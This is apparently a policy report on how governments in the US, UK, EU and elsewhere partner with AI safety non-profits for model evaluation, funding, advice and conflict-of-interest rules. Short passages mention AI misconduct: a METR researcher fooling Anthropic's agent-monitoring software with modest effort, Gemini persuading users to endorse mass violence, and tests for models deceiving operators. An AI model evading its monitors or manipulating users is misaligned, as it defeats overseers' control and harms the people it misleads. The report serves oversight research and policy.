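4. The approved program runs on the real model and the real questions, in a form or a place that neither side can look into.
5. Only the result they agreed on comes out, for example that the model answered 212 of the 500 questions correctly.

The fourth step is the hard one. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists several techniques that researchers have developed over decades for computing on data without sharing it. One is secure multi-party computation, which splits each secret number into random-looking pieces held by different machines.

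For example, suppose the secret numbers are 7 and 9, and all sums wrap round at 100, so that 107 counts as 7. We can split 7 into 52 and 55, and 9 into 80 and 29. The first machine gets 52 and 80, which add up to 32 after wrapping round. The second gets 55 and 29, which add up to 84. Neither machine can work out the original numbers from its own pieces. But 32 and 84 add up to 116, which wraps round to 16, the sum of 7 and 9. Multiplication takes more steps but works in a similar way, and a language model's answer is essentially a very long series of additions and multiplications.

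Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar with one machine. The owner encrypts the numbers, the machine calculates with the encrypted versions, and the owner decrypts the result, which is the same as if the machine had used the originals. Both techniques are far slower than ordinary computing, which matters when a model does billions of calculations for each word. A faster option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. Both sides then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

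Differential privacy protects the result rather than the calculation. If a test uses patients' records, say, even an average score could give away something about one patient. The software therefore adds a small random error before releasing the score. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the published result, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ in one person. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

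Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent, so the result reveals very little about whether that person was in the data. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more random error, which makes the score less accurate.

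A confidential test solves the problem of secrecy, but the company could still submit a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it sells. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, but only if the company allows that second check. If the test reveals only a score, nobody can read the model's answers and notice that a question was badly written, or that the model did something alarming on its way to a correct answer. The quality of the test they agreed on beforehand therefore matters more when the two sides hide more from each other.

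NIST names PySyft in its announcement but doesn't specify which of these techniques CAISI will use. It expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, and gives the example of measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. It also cites national security as a reason for keeping test material confidential. CAISI may therefore use the method first to measure productivity, though it would also suit tests for dangerous biological capabilities.

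### Agreements with other groups

The Consortium is METR and RAND's clearest documented tie to CAISI. They may also have undisclosed agreements. Unlike British contracts, CRADAs don't appear in procurement records, and the public often learns of one only if the agency or its partner announces it.

OpenMined is also a non-governmental partner in the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power and data. OpenMined's *Two Years In* reports that the group had received approval for a project with Indiana University to remove identifying details from medical texts while protecting privacy. The project is university research with a safety-minded partner and does not test for serious harm from advanced AI.

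### Why CAISI needs both the companies and the non-profits

CAISI can get an unreleased model only from its developer, and no agreement described here requires the developer to provide one. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to advise both companies on possible safety improvements. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies.

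By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because an ordinary model may refuse to explain how to attack a power grid, and testers learn little from the refusal about whether the model could explain it. If it could, someone who stole the model or got round its safeguards could obtain the explanation.

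In return, the companies receive feedback and a free assessment from people with access to secret information. NIST describes any resulting changes to products as voluntary. The government also uses the agreements to learn about international competition in AI. The centre has renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

The companies can't easily supply a test that outsiders would believe. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo have spent years designing tests for dangers that a company has less commercial reason to look for, such as a model deceiving its operators. The centre has also had trouble keeping its own leaders. Chris Fall became director in 2026 after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). With a small budget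 and unsettled leadership, the centre has good reason to borrow the non-profits' methods.

However, the government can borrow a group's methods without giving the group access. In its May announcement, NIST wrote that evaluators "from across government" may take part in the tests and give feedback through a taskforce of national security experts from different agencies. NIST didn't mention any non-profits. Some testing takes place in classified settings, which exclude anyone without a security clearance. A researcher at a safety group could therefore help write a test through the Consortium but never learn the results when CAISI runs it on an unreleased model.

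Developers also have more bargaining power with CAISI than safety groups do. CAISI would lose early access to Anthropic's models if Anthropic ended its agreement, whereas if METR left the Consortium, CAISI would lose some advice but could still use METR's published methods. CAISI therefore has more reason to avoid offending a developer than to avoid offending a safety group, whatever its staff think of either.

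### California's expert working group

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, turned to university researchers and a think tank for advice after vetoing a bill backed by a safety group. Senate Bill 1047, which had the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm as one of its sponsors, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and hire independent auditors. When Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, he announced that leading experts would help the state develop workable rules based on evidence about frontier models.

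He chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Researchers from the three institutions wrote much of the report. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

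Newsom requested this help instead of buying it through a tender, so the three institutions probably bore much of the cost themselves. That saved the state money, but it means state spending records don't reliably show who paid for the advice. Li, one of the leaders of the work, had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto and had co-founded an AI company, World Labs. She had a conflict of interest by the definition used here, though that is not evidence that it affected the text.

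The report's recommendations give some reason to doubt that the working group was set on sparing AI companies from regulation. The group didn't endorse or oppose any particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that the state set up a system for reporting harmful incidents.

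Much of it became law within months. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The legislature did less on outside testing. It required developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators but not to hire any, and it dropped an earlier version's audit requirement. The law therefore gives safety groups public documents to check but doesn't guarantee them any work.

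Close equivalents in other states are hard to find. Kansas has a much looser tie through the federal Consortium, which its Office of Information Technology Services joined at the start and still belonged to in October 2026. California's Department of Technology was also a founding member but is no longer listed. Membership gives state officials a chance to hear from METR or RAND, but it doesn't involve commissioning advice on what their own state should do, as Newsom's request did.

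## How have the European Union and other governments used safety groups?

The European Union pays safety groups to help it enforce its AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes can test unreleased models only if the developers agree. The act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these companies. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the office had no power to monitor them until a year later, according to The Next Web.

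The law lets the AI Office test models itself, and the Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. An outside tester's finding can therefore have legal consequences, which gives developers a stronger reason to attack the tester's methods or independence.

### The tender for technical assistance

In July 2025 the Commission invited bids to help the office judge these risks. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The Commission split the work into six lots, which organisations could bid for separately. SamuelK (2025) lists the planned value of each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

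| Lot | Planned value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattack | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The lot values add up to €9.08 million, the total given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, which came out before bidding opened. In July the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro put the total at €9.33 million (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), so the Commission may have raised the value of at least one lot.

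The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar tasks for contractors on the five risk lots. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much danger is too much. For the biological lot, they might imagine a novice trying to make a toxin, then set a limit on how much a model may improve the novice's chances. They then build tests that stay private to the Commission, add suitable public ones, and write a standard procedure for using them all. When the office asks, they also carry out red teaming or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task.

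Because the new tests are private, outside scientists can't check them for mistakes. The contractors also have influence at several stages, since the same group can help set a danger threshold, write the test for it and run it. The AI Office still makes the legal decisions, but it needs its own experts to challenge a contractor's advice. The European Commission (2026) has been recruiting technology specialists whose tasks may include building evaluation tools and benchmarks.

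### Who won the contracts

FAR AI, one of the non-profits in the US consortium, leads the EU consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) names two other members, the non-profits SecureBio and SaferAI. The three subcontractors are the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also a non-profit; Equistamp, an American company that builds and runs evaluations; and Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN weapons. FAR AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming on the manipulation lot.

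The biological work will last three years. If the six organisations split the planned value equally, each would get about €100,000 a year. That would pay for some staff time but probably wouldn't make a well-funded group dependent on the Commission. The groups may benefit more from being present when officials decide what counts as dangerous.

SecureBio will supply existing tests, including one of practical virology knowledge, and write new ones for threats that those tests do not cover. It will have human experts take tests so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs. SecureBio (2026) called this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after an award from the American centre, CAISI. CAISI has therefore apparently paid at least one safety group, although most of its documented ties to non-profits involve no payment.

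The Commission also hired METR and Equistamp to build tools for judging the risks of future models, according to The Irish Times (2026). The non-profit Epoch AI won a contract on loss of control. The Commission thus gets some of its expertise from American organisations, including METR, which has tested models for the companies the Commission supervises.

The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners including TNO, a Dutch public research organisation; Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit; and academics at Leiden and Oxford. The project runs until the end of 2028.

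Before the tender deadline, SamuelK complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the "same standard consultants" kept winning EU contracts on AI. He urged readers to bid so that they could gain "influence to shape AI in Europe". He worked for a company that helps bidders, so his employer had a commercial interest in more bids, though he offered his help free. A critic could fairly cite the post as evidence that some people saw the tender as a route to influence. But it doesn't show why FAR AI or METR bid, and a group can want influence because it thinks its advice is good.

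### Conflict-of-interest conditions for contractors

EU buyers distinguish ordinary conflicts of interest from "professional conflicting interests", which arise when a bidder's other work could make it do the contract badly. For example, an evaluator might go easy on a developer that was also its client. The buyer can reject such a bidder even if nobody on its staff stands to gain personally.

The European Commission attached a declaration covering both kinds of conflict to a separate tender for chatbots about EU digital laws. The same directorate ran the safety tender, so it probably asked for something similar there. A declaration only helps if officials look into the answers. For METR or Equistamp, officials would need to know which developers had paid the organisation or given it free access, and whether the same people would handle both jobs.

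SaferAI continued to speak in public after winning its contract. The Next Web quoted its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, calling an AI incident in the summer of 2026 a warning shot and saying, "We can't rely on luck in the future." Her remarks are some evidence that the contract doesn't stop SaferAI from speaking about AI risk in general. They are weaker evidence that it is free to criticise the Commission, since the Commission could welcome a warning about the companies it regulates.

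### The experts who drafted the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties of model makers only in broad terms. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. In September 2024 the AI Office announced 13 independent experts to chair or vice-chair the drafting. It had chosen them from applicants for their expertise and independence, and had also aimed for a balance of gender and nationality. Applicants were supposed to have no financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality.

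Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four groups in which the drafters worked. One covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including AI companies, took part in the wider process. The chairs had real influence because they wrote successive drafts and revised them in response to comments, but everyone else could see what they had changed.

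The final code came out in July 2025 with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The experts could propose its rules, but approval was up to the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that both then confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

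Several drafters had ties to organisations that also worked for governments. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, founded Mila, which Find a Tender lists as the supplier in the British contract for the International AI Safety Report. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, worked at GovAI, which later became a subcontractor in the EU tender. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the code and later won the sociotechnical lot, under which it will design a compliance toolkit.

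A rule against financial interests in AI companies doesn't cover the work an organisation could gain from the code. There is no evidence that Anderljung or Technopolis shaped the code to gain such work, and one vice-chair among 13 drafters would have found it hard to do so unnoticed. The AI Office could still have asked each drafter whether their employer planned to bid for enforcement work.

The Commission's research service also ran a pool of outside scientists from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out which models the law should cover and which might pose systemic risks. They produced six reports, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) said that their work informed the Commission's official guidelines for companies.

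### The scientific panel and its declarations

The AI Act also created a scientific panel that advises on how to test models and which ones to classify as risky, and that can alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) offered 60 seats for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Members serve as individuals, so METR can't hold a seat, but one of its employees could apply.

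Candidates may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, when they apply or during their term. They must also complete a declaration of interests, which covers:

- jobs, consultancy, legal work and unpaid posts in the past five years, if the organisation had an interest in the panel's field;
- decision-making roles and votes on scientific advisory bodies over the same period;
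- research support in those years, whether the candidate or their research organisation received it, including help other than money;
- investments in a relevant company worth more than €10,000 or carrying at least 5 per cent of the votes;
- patents, copyrights and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect;
- expert testimony for an interested organisation, or work representing interests in the field, in the past five years;
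- any interests of a spouse, child or parent that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence.

The form covers non-profits as well as companies. A former METR employee would probably have to declare that job, and a researcher whose institute got free computing power from a developer would have to declare that support. The outright ban is narrower and covers only the candidate's own employment and contracts. An employee of a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI might still qualify, and the Commission would have to decide whether the employer's tie to OpenAI mattered.

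If a candidate answers "yes" on the form, officials can clear them, refuse the appointment, or exclude them from certain meetings, drafts and votes. The Commission promised to publish members' declarations on its website but to ask search engines not to show them, so a journalist would need to look there to check a member's interests.

These rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and proposes the rules of procedure. The secretariat may also choose who drafts an alert, in consultation with the panel's chair. Members earn fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who writes an alert on the panel's own initiative may go unpaid. The Commission can dismiss a member who is no longer "capable of contributing effectively", a vague ground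 that it could in principle use to remove a member it finds awkward. The panel's opinions are public unless publishing them would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

The AI Office has also asked safety experts to help set standards for others in their field. The European Commission invited applications for a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators that model makers hire, with a deadline of 21 June 2026. Experienced evaluators are an obvious source of advice, but they could benefit from requirements that new competitors would struggle to meet. The office can reduce that risk by inviting smaller groups and publishing its reasons for each requirement.

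### Canada, Singapore and China

Canada gives ministers less say in choosing researchers. The federal government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 and promised C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal agency, runs projects on the government's priorities. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs a separate programme for questions that scientists propose. It works with three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

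CIFAR's role makes it harder for a minister to reward a friendly researcher or punish a critic. But the field is small, and colleagues of the programme's first two directors, Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of Vector, were likely to apply for grants, so CIFAR needed reviewers from outside both institutes. Researchers with these grants can normally publish as other academics do, whereas the government has more say over work it commissions.

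In 2024, Singapore's government made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The university employs the researchers, and public agencies provide much of the money. Singapore has since helped to lead joint tests with institutes abroad. In one exercise, published in June 2025, participants from nine governments or public institutes put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. An AI model graded the replies and people then checked its grades, which mattered because automatic graders can misread less common languages.

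These joint tests involve public bodies, and the participants publish the results together. The tests used models that anyone could download, so no company could prevent them by withholding access. Singapore's media and technology regulator worked more directly with a non-profit, Humane Intelligence, in late 2024, when the two ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models.

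In China the line between the state and independent groups is often unclear. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented abroad in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The Shanghai laboratory has government backing and both builds models and tests them for danger, roles that the EU tries to separate.

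Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, is closer to a Western safety group and describes itself as independent of government. In 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory, a state-backed developer, jointly published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Readers can't tell from the framework how freely Concordia could have disagreed in public.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the partner | Who publishes |
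|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety tender | The EU | The Commission, after competitive bids | The Commission, which keeps the new tests private |
| EU code of practice | The Commission, for organising the work | The AI Office, after an open call | The Commission |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, for requested tasks and travel | The Commission, after an open call | The panel's secretariat, with exceptions for secrets |
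| Canadian research through CIFAR | The federal government | CIFAR | Usually the researchers |
| Singapore's joint tests | Mostly the participating governments | The participating institutes | The participants jointly |
| China's association | Mostly state-backed members; no public budget | Unclear | The association or its members |

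## What does each side gain, and what does it give up?

A government that works with a safety group mainly gains expertise it would struggle to hire, and the group mainly gains money and standing. Both also claim larger benefits, such as neutral advice for the government and influence for the group, but the evidence for those is weaker.

### What the government gains

Skills in evaluating AI systems are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, lobbies for outside checks on AI companies, estimated that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

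Partners can also save time. Britain's Taskforce used them to start work within weeks. The EU's AI Office had until August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, to get the measurements it wanted of how AI models manipulate people. Apart Research, a safety group, ran a six-month task force to produce them. Sometimes a government can use a tool that a safety organisation has already built. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's software for running tests on a very large scale. But METR gives Hawk away, so a government doesn't need a partnership to use it.

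Private donors pay for some of this public work. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists a $500,000 grant to FAR AI for manipulation tests it is developing for the AI Office, and $200,000 for Apart's task force. The Commission had planned to spend €1.2 million on its whole manipulation contract. The Commission therefore pays less than the work costs.

Governments claim neutrality more often than any other benefit, but it is the hardest for them to demonstrate. METR takes no payment from AI companies and chooses its own methods. However, NPR reported METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR is surely more neutral than a developer's own testers, but it still has a reason to avoid annoying developers.

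### Have partners' findings changed official decisions?

Cases in which a safety group's test changed an official decision are hard to find. Most of the documented changes were made by companies. FAR AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That account comes from Founders Pledge, which has a reason to present FAR AI's work as a success. NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after tests by CAISI and UK AISI, but those are government bodies.

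Even official testers can have little influence. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but a struggle among the president's advisers settled the matter and the results made little difference. If so, a non-profit that had helped to design the tests would have had even less influence. Transformer is a news publication that wants a stronger CAISI and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety grant-maker, so its view of CAISI's weakness calls for some caution.

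In one case, officials apparently did want test results before they decided. The White House held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 partly to finish building its own testing framework, according to an Axios report cited by Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Secrecy also hides some influence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that UK AISI often keeps its results private, along with whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

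Advice seems to have had more effect than tests. Much of what California's expert group recommended became law, though its members came from universities and a think tank.

### What the government gives up

A ministry that can't run a test may not be able to check one either. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, evaluators check a test by reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or just tried every possible answer. They also look for questions that the model failed only because the question was faulty. An official who receives only the final score can't check for either problem.

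Britain's experience suggests that a government that can always call on outsiders will still train its own staff, contrary to another of the critics' worries. By March 2026 its institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Its free testing software, Inspect, is now popular with companies and other governments. By Transformer's count, CAISI has less than a third as many staff as the British institute, but its small budget explains that better than reliance on non-profits, which it has rarely paid.

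### What the safety group gains

Public money matters less to the best-known groups than to smaller ones. METR lists UK AISI as a funder, without giving an amount, and describes its EU contract as "a small part" of its income. Smaller groups have more reason to want government grants, but the grants are small. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the British Challenge Fund had £5 million in all. Even the fund's largest grants were worth less than IFP's estimate of what one technical employee costs CAISI in a year.

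Access to models usually comes from the companies. For its first report on risks across the industry, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher succeeded with modest effort, but METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models.

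There is no documented case of a safety group receiving classified information through one of these partnerships, and a group may not need it. Britain's testers don't type secrets into a company's model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they can ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can plan advanced experiments on that virus could also plan them on a dangerous one.

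METR's website lists its ties to public bodies, including its membership of California's Cybersecurity Task Force. METR evidently thinks readers will respect these connections. Partners' influence on government is harder to show. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in July 2026 the government announced that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Partners' findings that reach the institute therefore have a short route to the prime minister, but the public can't tell how many get that far.

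### What the safety group gives up

A well-funded group probably gives up staff time more than anything else. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A week of workshops with the AI Office takes a researcher away from testing models.

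A group that gets access to secrets usually gives up some freedom to publish. METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is an example, although no government was involved. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the full details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. A government could make a similar argument about weapons secrets, and a group that had accepted access on those terms would find it hard to refuse.

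A group may also lose some of its independence from government. This is hard to measure, because a group that softens its criticism to keep a minister's goodwill leaves no record of what it would otherwise have said.

### CAISI's budget beside METR's

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. A letter from members of the House, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), gives the same amount, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. CAISI also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years, bringing its funds for the year to about $15 million.

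The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies nearly $90 million. The two estimates roughly agree once the loan is counted.

METR can raise money on a similar scale to CAISI. In 2024 it received about $17 million through a single donor initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That was 70 per cent more than CAISI's yearly allocation, though the money may have to last several years. For 2026, METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

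IFP's cost model gives a rough idea of what CAISI could afford to buy from such a group. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds 10 per cent to the staff bill for overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that total for outside experts and 8 per cent for computing, which makes the whole budget about 1.3 times the staff bill (1.10 × 1.18). A budget of $10 million would therefore leave $7.7 million for staff, enough for 22 people, and about $850,000 for outside experts.

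| CAISI's yearly budget | Staff it could employ | Money for outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 allocation) | 22 | $0.85 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.3 million |
| $27 million (White House request for 2027) | 59 | $2.3 million |
| $84 million (IFP's recommendation) | 185 | $7.1 million |

CAISI's entire $10 million budget for outside experts would pay for two months of one of METR's main lines of work. So CAISI can't put much pressure on METR by offering or withdrawing money, and METR can afford to refuse a contract that lets officials veto publication. METR can also choose which of the government's questions to work on. To get more of METR's time, CAISI would have to offer something that donors can't, such as official standing or secret information. A small group that needs its next grant is in a much weaker position, and so is a supplier to the British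 institute, which has far more money and plenty of bidders.

METR's donors can't strengthen its position with the AI companies, however. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

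CAISI may soon be able to buy more. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, FedScoop reported, and a draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million.

### Hiring, contracting or trusting the developers

A government that doesn't want to rely on safety groups has three main alternatives.

| Source of expertise | Cost to the government | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | High and permanent | Slow to build, then quick | No outside clients, but staff answer to ministers and need developers' cooperation |
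| Commercial contractor | High, but ends with the contract | Weeks | Developers may also be clients |
| Developer's own tests | Little or nothing | Fastest | Lowest |
| Safety group | Often low, because donors share it | Weeks, if its staff are free | No owners seeking profit, but often needs developers' models |

In-house testing can require expensive buildings and computers as well as salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

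Hiring contractors avoids those permanent costs, but it isn't cheap. Britain paid Trail of Bits £406,100 for six weeks of cyber evaluations in 2023, more than CAISI would pay to employ a researcher for a year, though the fee may have covered a whole team. A large contractor may also have business ties that create a conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Accenture was already helping another part of Anthropic promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

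A developer can test fastest because it already has the model, but a government that relied on the developer's results would be relying on the developer's staff to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that.

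Civil servants have no outside clients, but they still need the companies' goodwill. In 2023, British officials asked the leading developers for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developers refused, and officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The developers did agree not to log the government's tests. Officials also came to believe that they should stay on good terms with the developers, because a quarrel could end their access to the models. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to protect its relations with the companies, and could hardly do otherwise while their cooperation was voluntary. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister later told Parliament that developers respect the institute and that this is "why it has early access". UK AISI therefore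 has much the same reason as METR to keep developers friendly, and hiring more civil servants wouldn't change that unless the law also required companies to hand over their models.

### Must a small field have close ties?

Some experts think close ties are unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. AI companies also keep hiring independent experts. Hashim estimates that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics or philosophy. A government that refused to work with anyone who had ties to a developer or another evaluator might have to rely on people who had never tested a frontier model.

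That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the ties are harmless. A government can still ask people to declare them, as the EU does for its scientific panel. The field can also grow, as the British institute has. But some of the institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so part of its growth only moved experts between employers.

IFP argues that governments should build their own capacity. After Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. A larger permanent team could have followed the models' progress and warned officials earlier. Leung's argument is about legitimacy. She told TIME that decisions about dangerous AI should be made by a body that represents the public, and voters can't remove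 the head of a non-profit.

But skilled staff are not enough. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, yet the White House largely bypassed CAISI when it dealt with Mythos. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. Staff may also not stay long, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", after which many would presumably return to the companies and safety groups they came from.

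A government can combine the two approaches. It needs enough staff of its own to specify a test, read the raw results and reject bad work, but it can buy specialised skills that it would rarely use. IFP's plan for a much larger CAISI still reserves money for outside experts, and IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organisations to estimate its cost.

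## How does capture work, and how could it be shown?

Officials who can't check a test have to trust whoever ran it. Most theories of how special interests exploit that trust come from research on railways, oil companies, utilities and banks, so they need some adjustment before they apply to charities that test AI models.

### Industries that want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Most discussions of regulatory capture now start from his article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there.

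Stigler began from the state's power to coerce. An industry can ask the state to give it money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices. Keeping rivals out is often better for the industry than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although by Stigler's figures $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. In return, an industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. The public rarely resists, because each person loses only a little and would have to spend time and money to find out about it.

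Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways had less to fear from trucks because rail journeys were long. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also studied when states began to license 11 occupations, and admitted that those results were "not robust". Since farmers also affected the truck limits, his evidence is stronger for the claim that organised interests shape rules than for the claim that the regulated industry normally wins.

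The economist Sam Peltzman later qualified the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A law requiring safety tests for AI models could have both effects.

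Stigler wrote that a "group of like-minded people" could use the state as an industry does, so his theory also covers a non-profit evaluator that lobbies to make its own test compulsory.

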